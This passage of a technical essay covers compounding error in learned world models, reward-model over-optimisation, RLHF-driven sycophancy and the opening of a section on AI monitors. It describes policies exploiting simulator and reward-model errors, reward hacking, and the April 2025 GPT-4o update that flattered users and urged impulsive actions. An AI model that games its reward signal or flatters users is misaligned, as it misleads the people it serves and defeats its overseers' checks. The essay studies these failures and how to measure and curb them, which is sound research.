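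$$E_{t+1}\le\|f(\hat s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|+\|f(s_t,a_t)-F(s_t,a_t)\|\le L\,E_t+\epsilon .$$

Since $E_0=0$, applying this $H$ times gives, for $L\neq1$,

$$E_H\le\epsilon\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1})=\epsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

This is the recursion from imitation learning with $L$ as the growth factor, so the bound levels off only if $L$ is below 1.

A test on recordings measures $\epsilon$ but not $L$, which depends on how the network responds to states slightly off the recorded path. The proof also works if $L$ is a property of the real environment, and engineers sometimes know that $L$. But then $\epsilon$ has to cover the network's error on its own predicted states, which the test can't measure because the recordings contain none of those states.

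The bound assumes that the actions are the same in both runs. When a policy chooses its actions from the predicted images, a wrong image also leads to a wrong action. If the model's prediction changes by at most $L_s$ per unit of change in the state and $L_a$ per unit of change in the action, and the policy's action changes by at most $L_\pi$ per unit of change in the state, the growth factor becomes

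$$L=L_s+L_aL_\pi .$$

Suppose $L_s=0.9$, $L_a=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$. With fixed actions, the error stays below 0.1 for any number of steps. With a policy that reacts sharply ($L_\pi=3$), the factor is 1.2 and the bound after 40 steps is 73. The same world model may therefore be reliable for a policy that reacts weakly but unreliable for one that reacts sharply.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) avoids this second path. Its world model receives the first image and the sequence of actions that the policy took in the real trial, so predicted images never affect the actions. Across six policies, the predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. That is a good result for the model's physics, but the method doesn't test the full loop and needs a real trial to supply the actions.

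Ma and colleagues studied the full loop by chaining 20 to 30 generated segments into each episode. People then graded whether the episode ended as the real one had and how realistic it looked. General video generators often started well, but over 40 seconds the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Some standard measures of video quality were misleading for choosing a model. Background stability had a correlation of −0.45 with the human grades, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background.

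### Fewer, longer steps

A model that predicts further ahead in each pass feeds its errors back fewer times over the same number of steps. In *Hybrid Neural World Models*, Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026) trained networks to predict up to 64 steps of a physics simulation in a single pass. They then fed each 64-step prediction back in, for up to eight passes (512 steps), and compared the results with those of an exact solver.

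From one pass to eight, the average error grew from 0.06 to 0.15 for a chemical reaction with moving fronts and from 0.18 to 0.32 for a bouncing ball. For a gas with shock waves, it stayed roughly flat. If each pass had added the same error, with no damping or cancellation, the total would have grown eightfold. The slower growth is encouraging, but the prediction for a ball in a closed box can be wrong by at most the size of the box, and this limit may explain part of the result. For the gas, most runs stayed accurate, but a few with badly timed shocks went wrong, which the average does not show.

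The same networks provide a warning signal. Let $f_T$ be the prediction over $T$ steps. Lakshmanan and Chopra compare one long jump with two half-length jumps:

$$\hat e(s)=\|f_T(s)-f_{T/2}(f_{T/2}(s))\|\le\epsilon+(1+L)\epsilon=(2+L)\,\epsilon .$$

The long jump is within $\epsilon$ of the truth, and two half-length jumps are within $(1+L)\epsilon$ by the bound above, with the environment's $L$. A large disagreement therefore means that at least one of the predictions is wrong or that the environment changes abruptly at that point. Close agreement does not show that the predictions are accurate. When Lakshmanan and Chopra trained networks only to make the two predictions agree, the networks learned to return their input unchanged.

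The disagreement signal worked well for networks trained on correct outputs. Handing the quarter of runs with the largest disagreement to the exact solver cut the average error by 43% to 52%, whereas a random quarter would have cut it by 25%. The signal failed for balls with very unusual bounciness and gravity, where at one prediction length it picked out the bad runs slightly worse than chance.

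### When a policy trains inside the model

Suppose a world model predicts 99% of recorded grasps correctly, but in the other 1% it shows the robot lifting an object that the gripper actually missed. These errors add at most one percentage point to the score of a policy trained elsewhere. But a policy trained inside the model can learn to cause those misses, because they earn the same reward as real successes. Its simulated success rate could approach 100% while its real one falls to zero, even though the model's error on the recordings would still be 1%.

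*DreamTrue* (2026) found errors of this kind when it compared simulated robot episodes with a physics simulator. Earlier world models showed failed grasps as successful. A line fitted to their results gave an apparent success rate of $0.919x+0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate, so a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed in about 9% of attempts. DreamTrue's own training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The policies in this test were fixed, so it does not show how far a trained policy would exploit errors in its favour.

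A bound from *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* shows why accuracy on recordings is not enough. Let $\pi_D$ be the policy that collected the recordings and $\pi$ the policy under test. The model's error on $\pi_D$'s data is $\epsilon_m$, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest difference between the two policies in any state, both measured by KL divergence. If rewards are at most $R_{\max}$ in size, the true value $V$ and the simulated value $\hat V$ satisfy

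$$|V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi)|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_m}+2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right).$$

Even if the model is perfect on the recordings ($\epsilon_m=0$), the second term remains, and it grows as training moves the policy away from $\pi_D$. However, the bound is too loose to guarantee much. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first term stays below a tenth of the largest possible value only if $\epsilon_m$ is below 0.0000005.

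### Branched rollouts

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, reduced both kinds of error with *branched rollouts*. Instead of simulating whole episodes from the start, the model begins at states recorded in the real environment and predicts only $k$ steps from each. The policy trains on these short pieces, then acts in the real environment, which supplies new recordings for the model. After collecting terms, their guarantee is

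$$V(\pi)\ge V_{\text{branch}}(\pi)-2R_{\max}\left[\frac{\gamma^k\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{k\,\epsilon_m'}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_m'$ is the model's error when the *new* policy chooses the actions. Both errors are total variation distances, which range from 0 to 1. The first term accounts for starting from an older policy's states. It shrinks as $k$ grows because a longer branch gives the new policy more time to reach states of its own. The second term grows with $k$ because each simulated step adds model error.

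The best rollout length depends on the size of the model's error, $\epsilon_m'$, relative to the change in the policy, $\epsilon_\pi$. At $\gamma=0.99$, it is about 11 steps if $\epsilon_m'$ is nine tenths of $\epsilon_\pi$ and about 70 steps if it is half. If the two are equal, the best choice under the bound is to use almost no simulation. On a simulated four-legged walker, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match the performance a strong model-free algorithm reached in 3 million.

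More recent systems do without new real data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned its Minecraft policy inside a world model trained on recordings. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in under 1% of attempts. Its simulated episodes begin from recorded play, and training penalises the policy for moving away from one that imitates the human players. The penalty keeps $\epsilon_\pi$ small, which matters more here because there are no new recordings to check the model against. The penalty also limits how far the policy can improve on the players.

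### Which next state is correct?

Training a world model on its own predictions would reduce drift if someone could supply the correct next state for each predicted one. DAgger gets its correct answers from an expert. For a world model, that expert would be the real environment, but nobody can set the environment to a state that exists only in the model's predictions, so the available methods use substitutes.

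| Method | Input during training | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Data as Demonstrator | The model's prediction after several steps | The next recorded state of the same episode |
| Pushforward training | The model's prediction after one or a few steps | The next recorded state of the same episode |
| Self Forcing | The model's own earlier frames | None for single frames; the whole clip should resemble a teacher model's clips |
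| Clean Forcing | The model's own earlier frames | The frozen model's prediction from a clean history |

*Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models* (Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell, 2015) introduced Data as Demonstrator. The method runs the model forward from a recorded state, then trains it to map each predicted state to the recorded state that came next. *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers* (Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling, 2022) introduced pushforward training, which does much the same during ordinary training. The network predicts a step, takes its own prediction as input, and learns only from the error of the final step.

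Both targets teach the model to return to the recorded path, even when the real world would not. Suppose a ball moves 1 metre per step and the model places it 0.1 metres too far ahead. The recording teaches the model that a ball in that position moves only 0.9 metres, although a real ball would still move 1 metre. The problem is worse when outcomes are random. If a real cup fell to the left and the model predicted an equally likely fall to the right, the target shows the cup jumping from right to left. Scheduled sampling has the same flaw when it trains a language model to follow "Los" with "York".

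*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this conflict by matching whole clips instead of individual frames. The model generates each clip from its own frames, and training moves the distribution of these clips towards that of a teacher model. The cup can fall to the right as long as the rest of the clip shows it there. Earlier theory in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* supports this approach. If training matches the distribution of whole simulated runs, the evaluation error due to the model grows linearly with the effective horizon instead of quadratically, though the error due to a change of policy still grows quadratically.

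A researcher's blog post, *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, points out that Self Forcing trains on clips of about five seconds, so anything longer is extrapolation. The post also reports that the largest commercial video models show hardly any visual collapse. Scale may well postpone the collapse, but a video that stays sharp can still predict the wrong events.

### Clean Forcing

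Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Forcing*, get their targets from the model itself. Their video generator produces a few frames at a time by removing noise, using the earlier frames as history. Training goes as follows:

1. Let the model generate a long video, so that its history drifts.
2. Take a few of the generated frames and add noise to them.
3. Have the frozen model denoise these frames with a clean history in place of the drifted one.
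4. Train a small add-on network so that the model gives the same answer with the drifted history.

Because the noisy frames are identical in both cases, any difference between the two outputs comes from the history. About 95% of that difference was the same regardless of the random noise, so a network can learn to correct it. The clean histories can be five-second clips that the model generates in one piece, without feedback.

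Wang and colleagues measured drift as the image-quality score of the first fifth of a 50-second video minus the score of the whole video. Drift fell from 11.3 to 1.65 without any real video, and to −0.16 with 40 real clips. In a smaller ablation, training on the original model's drifted histories removed 66% of the drift. A round of DAgger, with histories from the corrected model, raised this to 70%, and penalising the effect on the next frames raised it to 73%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of target. When the noisy frames came from real footage, the history and the frames often belonged to different scenes, and drift increased.

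The released Self Forcing model had a drift of only 1.08, yet people comparing the last ten seconds preferred Clean Forcing (with real clips) to it 84% of the time. The image-quality score therefore seems to miss some drift that people notice. Neither test measures whether the predicted events are correct. The clean target is still the model's own prediction, so if the model wrongly predicts from a clean history that a gripper passes through a cup, Clean Forcing will preserve that mistake.

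### When a solver can label every state

In a physics simulation, the exact solver can start from almost any state, including those that only a neural surrogate would produce. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, replaced part of a simulation of a collapsing star with a network that computes how neutrinos exchange energy with matter. The network's outputs become part of the next state. Because the solver can provide correct labels for the states that result, missing labels can't explain the remaining difficulties.

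In the phase before the star's core rebounds, labelling the network's own states and retraining on them helped the simulation run longer before crashing. It ran for 102 steps before retraining, and for 150, 116, 286 and 163 steps after successive rounds. Keeping the best network and favouring recent states raised this to 557 steps. Thümmler and Kuroda then added a penalty on how strongly the network responds to its own fed-back outputs, which in effect lowers $L$. With the penalty, the median over five random seeds was 1,086 steps, only 2% of the 53,203 steps in this phase.

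After the rebound, the same retraining made all five networks worse, and average survival fell from 64 steps to 6. Thümmler and Kuroda suggest that the extra data drew the network towards correcting extreme states at the expense of normal ones. Lakshmanan and Chopra similarly found that a small share of training on the network's own states helped, but training only on those states gave errors three to nine times as large.

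Pushforward training showed the opposite pattern, making no measurable difference before the rebound but extending survival after it from 31 to 65 steps. It also removed the instability in the dense core that had ended the earlier run. The new run failed in a thin outer region instead, because the training had covered only two cells, both in the core. The doubling is weak evidence because it compares one run with another, and in a different test five seeds of the same network lasted between 666 and 1,862 steps. The change of location is more convincing, since networks that differed only in their seed usually failed in the same region.

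Ordinary accuracy tests could not have predicted any of these results. Across 14 networks, one-step error had a rank correlation of −0.04 with survival once Thümmler and Kuroda accounted for the type of training data. Simulations that survived could also be inaccurate. One sent 99.88% of its calculations to the exact solver and never crashed, but after 6,000 steps its central density was 19.9% too low. The error grew linearly, as one would expect if the network's small errors were all in the same direction.

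### Ranking policies and estimating failure rates

A simulator with known drift can still show which of two policies is better if the drift affects both about equally. In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulated scores of eight policies correlated at 0.989 with a leaderboard of real-robot trials. But the quality of the model matters a lot. *BWM* (2026) compares six world models on the same five policies and finds correlations with a physics simulator ranging from 0.48 to 0.99. Generating images faster can also reduce accuracy. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two robot policies when they generated images in two denoising steps.

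A world model's estimates can correlate highly with true success rates and still misrank the best policies. That error matters most to a developer, who can easily tell bad policies from good ones but usually has to choose between several good ones. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested a fine-tuned video model called Wan2.2 on eight policies, with success rates in a physics simulator from 29% to 85%. The correlation between the model's estimates and these rates was 0.91. But the model underrated the three best policies, estimating 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7% when the true rates were 79%, 82% and 85%, and so placed the best policy third. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly.

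Absolute success rates are harder to estimate, because a correlation stays the same if the simulator adds a constant to every score or halves them all. There is no standard correction either. The Veo simulator's success rates were too low, whereas both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than on real robots. The latter comparison had only five real trials per task and policy.

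A developer can correct the bias by running some scenes both in the simulator and on a real robot, then adding the average difference to the simulated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of scenes on the real robot and 60% in the simulator, and every scene where it succeeds in the simulator is also a real success. The difference is 1 in a fifth of the scenes and 0 in the rest, so its variance is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. The variance of the real outcomes is also $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, so the developer would need as many real trials as without a simulator. Giving the simulated outcomes half weight reduces the variance to 0.10 and the number of real trials needed by 37.5%. The size of this reduction depends on how well the simulator matches reality scene by scene, which a correlation across policies doesn't measure.

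This method does not work for rare failures. If a policy does something dangerous once in 10,000 episodes and the simulator wrongly shows such an event once in 100, then 10,000 simulated episodes contain about 100 false alarms and perhaps one real failure. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 real trials without a failure.

Simulators are more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen, because a single real trial can confirm a predicted failure. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Google team edited hazards into pictures of a robot's workspace and simulated the policy starting from those pictures. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still inside. The team staged both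 scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour, but they don't report how often such predictions are false.

A lack of failures in a simulator is much weaker evidence that a policy is safe. The Veo simulator models contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one of its videos a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Its episodes last only eight seconds, so a failure that takes a minute to develop could not have occurred in them.

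## Reward models: how optimisation moves the data

A reward model doesn't take its own scores as input, but training uses them to change the language model, so the reward model soon has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. Training also favours answers that the reward model overrates, much as a policy trained inside a world model exploits that model's errors.

### From comparisons to a new policy

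The pairs of answers that people compare come from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually a language model that has learned only from example answers. Call the preferred answer in a pair $y_w$ and the other $y_l$. The logistic rule that links score differences to preferences is called the Bradley–Terry model, and fitting the reward model $R$ to it means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(R)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\right],$$

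where $x$ is the prompt. If people prefer one answer to another 60% of the time, the loss is smallest when the scores differ by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

A reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[R(x,y)\right]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term penalises the policy for moving away from the answers the reward model learned from, and a smaller $\tau$ lets it move further. The exact maximum, which real training only approximates, is

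$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\tau}.$$

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the term "exponential tilt" for multiplying each answer's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A rare answer can therefore become the most common one if its score is high enough.

Suppose $\pi_0$ writes a bad answer once in 10,000 times. Bad answers have a true value of 0, and all others have a true value of 0.5. The reward model scores the others correctly but gives bad answers a 1. At $\tau=0.1$, the optimal policy writes bad answers 1.5% of the time. At $\tau=0.05$, it writes them 69% of the time, so the average score rises from 0.50 under $\pi_0$ to 0.84, while the average true value falls from 0.50 to 0.16. A test on recorded comparisons would hardly detect the error, because only about two pairs in 10,000 contain a bad answer.

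The distance from $\pi_0$, measured by KL divergence, takes the place of the horizon. A policy that *always* writes the bad answer has a KL divergence of $\log 10{,}000$ from $\pi_0$, or about 9.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). In general, a behaviour with starting probability $p$ can reach probability 1 at a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$.

### The over-optimisation curves

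Measuring the effect directly would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a smaller model and treated the gold model's score as the truth.

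They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers. Picking the best of $n$ doesn't create a loop, but the chosen answers still have a different distribution from the rest. Their KL divergence from $\pi_0$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the starting policy's true score set to zero, these two curves fitted the results:

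$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on which of the two methods is used and on the size of the reward model. The first term is the gain from optimisation, and the second is the damage, which eventually outweighs the gain. The table shows the best-of-$n$ curve for the illustrative values $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, which don't come from the experiments.

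| Answers per prompt, $n$ | KL | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The score peaks at $d=a/(2b)=2$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. With these coefficients, the score would return to zero far beyond that range. For any coefficients, the best-of-$n$ curve reaches zero at 4 times the KL of its peak, and the reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times.

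KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL for the same gain, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. Within one method, the KL at which the true score peaked was more predictable, and it was almost the same for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Larger reward models gave higher true scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

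Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall after the peak. If the score were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the true value, half of every gain in the score would be real, and the true value would keep rising. The errors must therefore have some structure. For example, they may be larger on answers that $\pi_0$ rarely produces.

### Newer tests of the curves

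Later experiments have reproduced the rise and fall. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose and then fell as $n$ grew. This is useful evidence because accuracy was measured against correct answers rather than another neural network's scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit.

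Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. In a simplified setting where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, they prove that no method can gain more than

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL allowed and $p$ is the probability that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Even at $p=1$, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 lifts the limit set by the data only from $3.8s$ to $5.2s$. Five hundred times as many labels therefore add 37%. It also follows that developers should let the KL budget grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

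They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, and a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The square-root curve's advantage was clearer for the larger reward models. These results strongly support slow growth, but its exact form is less certain. The experiment covered distances only up to 8 nats and trained no policy, so it adds little evidence about the decline at larger distances.

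*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) finds that results improved with larger policies and larger judges across 16 configurations. It does not present its KL curves as quantitative evidence, because the researchers could not fully reconstruct how earlier processing had produced the KL distances.

### Low error and high regret

*Regret* is the true reward that a policy loses compared with a better one. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, warn that a reward model's accuracy on its training data does not guarantee low regret for the policy trained on it. A short inequality shows when the guarantee fails. Let $R^*$ be the true reward, $\varepsilon^2$ the reward model's mean squared error on answers from $\pi_0$, and

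$$C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right].$$

$C$ is 1 if the policy hasn't changed, and large if it favours answers that $\pi_0$ seldom wrote. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every policy satisfies

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R-R^*]\right|\le\varepsilon\sqrt{C(\pi)}.$$

In the example with the rare bad answer, $\varepsilon$ is only 0.01. But a policy that always writes that answer has $C=10{,}000$, so its average score can be wrong by as much as $0.01\times100=1$, which is its actual error.

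If $\pi_0$ gives every possible answer a probability of at least $q$, then $C$ can't exceed $1/q$, and an error well below $\sqrt q$ guarantees low regret. For any fixed error, though, the guarantee no longer holds if some answer is rare enough. Language models spread their probability over so many long answers that $q$ is far too small for the guarantee to be useful.

Choosing answers more cleverly can't fully remove the problem. Huang, Block and colleagues considered methods that can sample answers from $\pi_0$, look up their probabilities and score them with the reward model. For any such method, some combination of true and learned rewards causes a regret of at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$, where $C^*$ is a limit on $C$ for the better policy. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C^*=10{,}000$, the regret is at least 0.25.

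Accuracy on recorded comparisons is a weak basis for choosing a reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) reports that reward models with high accuracy on an existing dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own answers trained the policy poorly and tended to cause *reward hacking*, in which the reward model's score rises while the true reward falls.

### What regularisation can guarantee

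A penalty on distance limits $C$, but KL is a lenient measure of distance. Always writing the bad answer costs 9.2 nats of KL, whereas its $\chi^2$ divergence from $\pi_0$, which equals $C-1$, is 9,999. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a guarantee on this second measure. Let $r$ be the correlation between learned and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. With gains measured in standard deviations,

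$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\text{gain in score}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

At a correlation of $r=0.9$, a policy that always wrote the bad answer would need to raise its score by 44 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the required penalty weight, which is proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ and so is zero only when the correlation is perfect.

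One of Laidlaw and colleagues' tests used a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars help to regulate traffic. The learner was rewarded for average speed, while the true goal was short commutes. Higher speeds and shorter commutes are correlated when people drive normally, but optimising speed alone made commutes longer than before. When training penalised changes in the states the cars reached, as well as in their actions, commutes became shorter. The same held in their simulations of a pandemic and of blood glucose control, and in a language model task.

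The ordinary KL penalty gives less protection. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it acted like early stopping and didn't improve the true score at any given KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reward error is heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are not very rare, some policies obtain an arbitrarily high score despite the penalty while being no more useful than $\pi_0$. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring about this extreme failure but doesn't rule out ordinary over-optimisation.

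### Retraining on the new policy's answers

If the reward model fails because the policy's answers have changed, developers can collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain it. This is the counterpart of DAgger, with people judging what the current policy writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this method over four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), using a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold model supplied new labels for 1,000 prompts.

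The gap between learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL of about 200 nats, but in the fourth it stayed positive when each round started again from $\pi_0$. This held even for reward models trained only on the newest labels, so more data alone can't explain the improvement. Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better still. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

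The best procedure kept all the data and restarted the policy from $\pi_0$ in every round, which is close to what DAgger does. Policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised in the first two rounds and never recovered, and their average gold score did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. Their answers had also become less varied, so the reward model probably learned less from the new comparisons. The models were small, and using the larger of the two reward models made other procedures more competitive.

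Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama's method corrects the reward model without any new labels. It gives each old comparison the weight

$$w=\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_l\mid x)},$$

so that pairs the current policy would be likely to write count for more. The correction matters when the reward model is misspecified, because no single setting of its parameters is then best for both old and new answers. With two such corrections during training, a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for standard training. On a chatbot task the gains were only about three or four percentage points.

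The weights may explain only part of this. Ackermann and colleagues also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous policy instead of from $\pi_0$. In a separate single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. They also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to avoid unstable estimates, so a ratio of a million becomes 1.014. No weighting can supply information about answers that are missing from the data. If $\pi_0$ produces a bad answer once in 10,000 times, a thousand comparisons will probably contain none.

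*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels by continually adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers. This improved the true reward during training and on a separate test set.

### When the people judging are mistaken

A gold model is right by definition, so experiments that use one can't show what happens when the labels are systematically wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse that case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief.

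Suppose $\pi_0$ agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and people prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one in 60% of comparisons. A perfectly fitted reward model then scores agreement 0.41 higher than correction. The exponential tilt multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{1/\tau}$, so the policy agrees 65% of the time at $\tau=0.2$ and 94% at $\tau=0.1$. This shift occurs even though the reward model predicts the labels as well as any model could.

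Fresh labels from the same people would contain the same preference. Retraining can amplify its effect if each round measures KL from the previous policy, because every round multiplies the odds again. Five rounds at $\tau=1$ have the same effect as one round at $\tau=0.2$. Asking several people about each pair helps only if their errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking their agreement would not remove it.

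To measure how common such preferences are, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. On 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, so optimisation amplifies whichever tendency the reward model has on a question. A language model wrote the test answers on instruction, so the 30–40% figure could be different for answers it would give unprompted.

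Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs. The penalty requires a detector of agreement, which is another learned surrogate that the policy could learn to exploit.

### Judges outside the loop

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can approve a worse policy if it sees only the loop's own data. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with driving policies. In each round, the policy proposes 20 plans for every recorded scene, a learned critic picks one, the policy retrains on the chosen plans, and a judge decides whether to keep the new version. The researchers compared judges inside the loop with a "sealed" judge, which scored the policies on 16,685 frames from Boston. No policy trained on data from that city, and the training process had no access to the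 scores.

They split the difference between the gain that the loop reports and the gain in Boston into two parts:

$$\text{reported gain}-\text{sealed gain}=\text{judge error}+\text{transfer gap}.$$

Judge error is the error in the judge's scores on the loop's own data. The transfer gap is the part of a real gain on those data that does not carry over elsewhere. A better reward model can reduce judge error but not the transfer gap.

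In one set of runs, the true driving score (from 0 to 1) rose by about 0.05 on the loop's evaluation frames but fell by 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. A judge with the exact scores for the loop's frames would have kept 8 of the 15 new policies, all of which did worse in Boston. The drop came mostly from overfitting to the loop's own scenes rather than from the unfamiliar city, since about 70% of it also appeared on new recordings from the training cities.

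Errors by the judge also did harm. In one round of a robot task, a success classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures; in those it accepted, the robot was still holding the object at the edge of the basket. In a driving loop designed to produce real improvements, the learned critic rejected 10 of the 11 first-round gains that the sealed judge accepted. That loop started at 0.638 and ended at 0.674 with the sealed judge and 0.649 with the critic.

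The sealed judge isn't always the better choice. In the same loop, exact scores on the loop's own frames led to an even better policy, at 0.689, because in that case the gains carried over and the sealed test was more cautious. A sealed judge also isn't entirely independent of the optimisation, since keeping only the policies it approves is a form of selection, but one decision per round gives a policy far less to exploit than a score for every plan.

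### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that together these changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

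Before release, the update scored well on OpenAI's own test sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward signal, so it could share the signal's bias towards agreeable answers. More feedback of that kind would not have revealed the problem.

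Biased labels explain the episode at least as well as an inaccurate reward model does. On Gao and colleagues' curves, the score rises while the people whose preferences it is meant to predict become less satisfied, but the users in this trial approved. ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this produces more sycophancy than using independent raters would, because people who hold a false belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it.

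OpenAI's account doesn't show how much each change contributed. It includes no reward scores, KL divergences or results with single changes removed, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The episode is good evidence that a developer can miss a harmful shift when its tests rely on the same sort of approval as its training. It is much weaker evidence that too much optimisation caused the shift, since a change in the mix of reward signals could have had the same effect without any more training than usual.

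## Monitors: from recorded data to live use

Monitors include probes, which read a model's activations, and trained classifiers and prompted language models, which read its text. Language models usually handle unfamiliar inputs better but cost far more to run, so developers can combine them with probes. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, using a probe for most prompts and sending the 8% whose probe scores were least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars were wide.

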